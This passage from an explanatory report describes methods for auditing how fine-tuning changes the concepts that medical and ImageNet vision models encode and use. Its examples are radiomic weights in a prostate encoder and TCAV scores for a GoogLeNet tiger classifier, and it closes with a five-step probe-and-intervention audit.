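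1. Train a small two-layer network to relate the radiomic features of the scans to the pretrained encoder's activations. The first layer handles non-linear relationships, and the second is linear, so people can inspect its weights.
2. Fine-tune the encoder. Keep the first layer of the small network fixed and fit the second layer again, using the fine-tuned encoder's activations.
3. Compare the second layer's weights before and after. A change in the weights for a radiomic feature indicates that the encoder's emphasis on it has changed.

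The scans came from two collections, UCLH and ReIMAGINE. Across several tasks, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently changed the encoder's sensitivity to texture and brightness, but which radiomic features it strengthened or weakened depended on the task. A version trained to outline tumours therefore needs a separate audit from one trained to grade them.

These weights can change without any change in how well one can recover a feature. In a simple linear case, suppose a texture value t appears in the activations as (2t, 0) before fine-tuning and as (0, 2t) afterwards. The weight from t to the first neuron falls from 2 to 0 and the weight to the second rises from 0 to 2, but t is as easy to recover as before. If fine-tuning instead doubled all the activations, every weight from t to the activations would double without any gain in information. To test whether texture has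 become easier or harder to recover, one can train a new probe on each encoder to predict it and compare the probes' errors on new patients.

The fixed first layer keeps the comparison consistent, but it was fitted to the pretrained encoder, so it may suit that encoder better and miss non-linear relationships that only appear after fine-tuning. Radiomic features often overlap in what they measure. If two texture measures rise and fall together, a new fit can shift weight from one to the other even though the encoder treats both as before.

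According to the *ProFound* paper, the men in the UCLH collection were enrolled for treatment of a specific part of the prostate and are likely to have larger and more obvious tumours. Findings from their scans may not hold for a screening programme, where most tumours would be smaller. Radiomic formulas also describe patterns in the image data but not their causes. An unusual texture could come from a tumour or from a particular scanner, and the weights alone would not show which.

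### A tiger classifier fine-tuned on generated images

An experiment on everyday photographs went a step further and measured which concepts affected a classifier's output. Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, studied how GoogLeNet, an older CNN trained on ImageNet, recognises tigers. They used TCAV, a method that works on two sets of pictures, one showing a concept and one chosen at random. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the direction v that points from the random pictures towards the concept represents it. The TCAV score is then:

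share of tiger photographs for which g · v > 0

g is the gradient of the tiger score with respect to the activations. A score of 0.66 means that moving the activations slightly in the concept's direction would raise the tiger score for 66% of the photographs.

TCAV normally requires people to guess which concepts to test. Taparia and colleagues instead used an image generator to produce the concept pictures, starting from 20 short prompts per class, and trained it to favour pictures with higher TCAV scores. For tigers, "orange black and white" and "orange and black" both scored 0.66. The prompt "blurry image", which corresponded to the background, scored 0.62, so the background seemed to matter almost as much as the animal.

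To correct this, Taparia and colleagues fine-tuned GoogLeNet on 100 generated tiger pictures based on the two colour concepts. Both colour scores rose to 1.0 and a new concept, "whiskers", appeared, while accuracy stayed about the same at 65.6%. They conclude that the classifier now uses only the tiger, not the background.

The scores don't establish that conclusion. TCAV scores for different concepts don't sum to a fixed total, so "blurry image" could have kept its influence while the colours gained some. The score also depends only on the sign of g · v, so a rise from 0.66 to 1.0 means the colours now help in every photograph, but perhaps very little in each.

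The comparison is also not fully controlled, because the generator adapts its pictures to the classifier being tested. The same prompt may have produced different pictures after fine-tuning, so "orange and black" may not have meant quite the same thing in both measurements. Using the same pictures for both models would avoid this. The choice of layer can matter as much as fine-tuning did here. In a separate test on the original GoogLeNet, the score for stripes was 0.67 in one layer and 1.00 in a later one.

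The main limitation is that the experiment covered one class in one network after one fine-tuning run. It also had no comparison model fine-tuned on 100 ordinary tiger photographs, so the generated pictures may not have caused the change. Still, the experiment shows that a small amount of training can change TCAV scores considerably while accuracy hardly changes, so an audit is worth repeating even after a minor update.

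### A before-and-after audit

Each check needed for these problems exists, but no study in this area has combined them all. The table lists the checks in a reasonable order, with the access each one needs.

| Step | Fine-tuned model | Pretrained model | Labelled images | False conclusion it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the concepts | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | "We found no shortcut", when nobody looked for the likely ones |
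| 2. Train new probes | Weights | Weights | Yes, for every concept | "The concept is gone", when only its direction has changed |
| 3. Fit a new or shared dictionary | Weights | Weights | Only to check what entries mean | "Nothing else changed", when the list missed something |
| 4. Intervene on the concept | Weights | Only to compare use before and after | A few, to find the direction | "The model uses it", when a probe can merely read it |
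| 5. Test on shifted images | Answers are enough | Only to trace a fault to pretraining | Yes | "The model is reliable", when the test images share its shortcuts |

The list in step 1 should cover the concepts the task needs and those that should not matter, such as the ruler, the camera, the hospital or the patient's sex. It should also include known biases of the pretrained model, even those with no obvious connection to the new task. Experts may miss some concepts. Taparia and colleagues showed 19 machine-learning engineers three concepts that influenced GoogLeNet's recognition of zebras. All of them picked stripes, but most missed the one corresponding to background trees. Automatic searches can add candidates. The same researchers' method gave female faces a higher score than male ones on a classifier trained to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, which is consistent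 with a known gender bias in that task.

The images in step 2 should come from the place where the model will be used. Three scores per concept and layer can distinguish most cases: the pretrained model with its own probe, the fine-tuned model with the old probe, and the fine-tuned model with a new probe. If these are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.89, the ruler feature has moved. If they are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.62, a linear probe can no longer recover most of it from that layer.

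The images also have to separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it. If most rulers appear next to malignant moles, a probe for rulers can score well by detecting malignancy. Using 200 images for each combination (malignant or benign, with or without a ruler) removes this clue. Holding out entire hospitals for testing also helps, since a probe may recognise the site instead of the concept, as it could with the polar bears by recognising zoos that kept only females.

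Probes can test only the concepts on the list, so step 3 uses a dictionary. The auditor can train a crosscoder on both models or fit a separate dictionary to each. A dictionary trained on one model and applied to the other favours the first, a problem that also affected Mammo-SAE. Before interpreting any entry, the auditor should check that the dictionary reconstructs both models' activations well on the deployment images. The auditor then inspects the entries that differ most between the models and adds anything unexpected they respond to, such as a watermark, to the list for another round of probing.

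By step 4, the auditor knows which features the model encodes and has to find out which ones it uses. One can remove the ruler direction from the activations, measure how the diagnosis changes, and compare this with the effect of removing components of similar strength along random directions. The ruler direction may also carry other information, so it helps to intervene on the image as well. Taparia and colleagues used a segmentation model to find the image regions that matched a concept, then gradually deleted them while tracking the classifier's output. Deleting pixels creates unnatural images, though, so the two kinds of intervention are more convincing together than either is alone. An auditor with both the original and fine-tuned weights can also use reversion and retention to find out which weight updates the behaviour depends on.

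In step 5, the auditor checks whether the effect is large enough to matter in practice. The auditor can use the measure that Salman and colleagues applied to yellow squares. Suppose the classifier diagnoses 1,000 photographs without rulers correctly. Pasting in a ruler makes 120 of the answers wrong, while pasting in a plain grey strip of the same size makes 20 wrong. The strip shows how many errors come from covering part of the picture, so the ruler itself probably causes about 100 of the 120 errors, equal to 10% of the 1,000 photographs.

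Even if none of the model's predictions change across 300 photographs, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. This step should also include real photographs from other hospitals and cameras, because pasted objects test only the shortcuts that somebody thought of.

The steps can disagree. If a new probe finds the ruler but neither intervention changes the diagnosis, the model encodes rulers without noticeably depending on them in those images. That is better than relying on them, but training a new head on the same encoder later could make the diagnosis depend on rulers again, so the finding belongs in the model's documentation.

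### Auditing without the pretrained model

Companies often release or sell a fine-tuned model without the version it came from. An auditor who has the fine-tuned model's weights can still train probes, fit a dictionary, intervene on concepts and test shifted images. These checks show what the model encodes and uses now, which is what most users need to know. But the auditor can't tell from them whether fine-tuning strengthened or weakened a concept, and a probe's score is harder to interpret without the original model for comparison. Another public model of similar size can serve as a rough substitute. If a probe for rulers scores 0.90 on both the fine-tuned model and an unrelated public one, the score isn't unusual, but fine-tuning may still have changed the feature.

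An auditor can sometimes also trace where a bias came from. If the fine-tuning images are available, the auditor can train a network on them from scratch for comparison, as in the chain-link experiment. If the fine-tuned model reacts to a pattern and the new network doesn't, the reaction probably came from pretraining. This works only if the new network is reasonably accurate, which may require more images than the developer used for fine-tuning.

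An auditor who can see only the model's answers can use only the list of concepts and the tests on images. Pasting, deleting and recolouring objects can still reveal which changes affect the diagnosis, and so can photographs from new hospitals. These tests can't find a feature that no test image triggers, such as a reaction to a yellow square if nobody has thought to test one.
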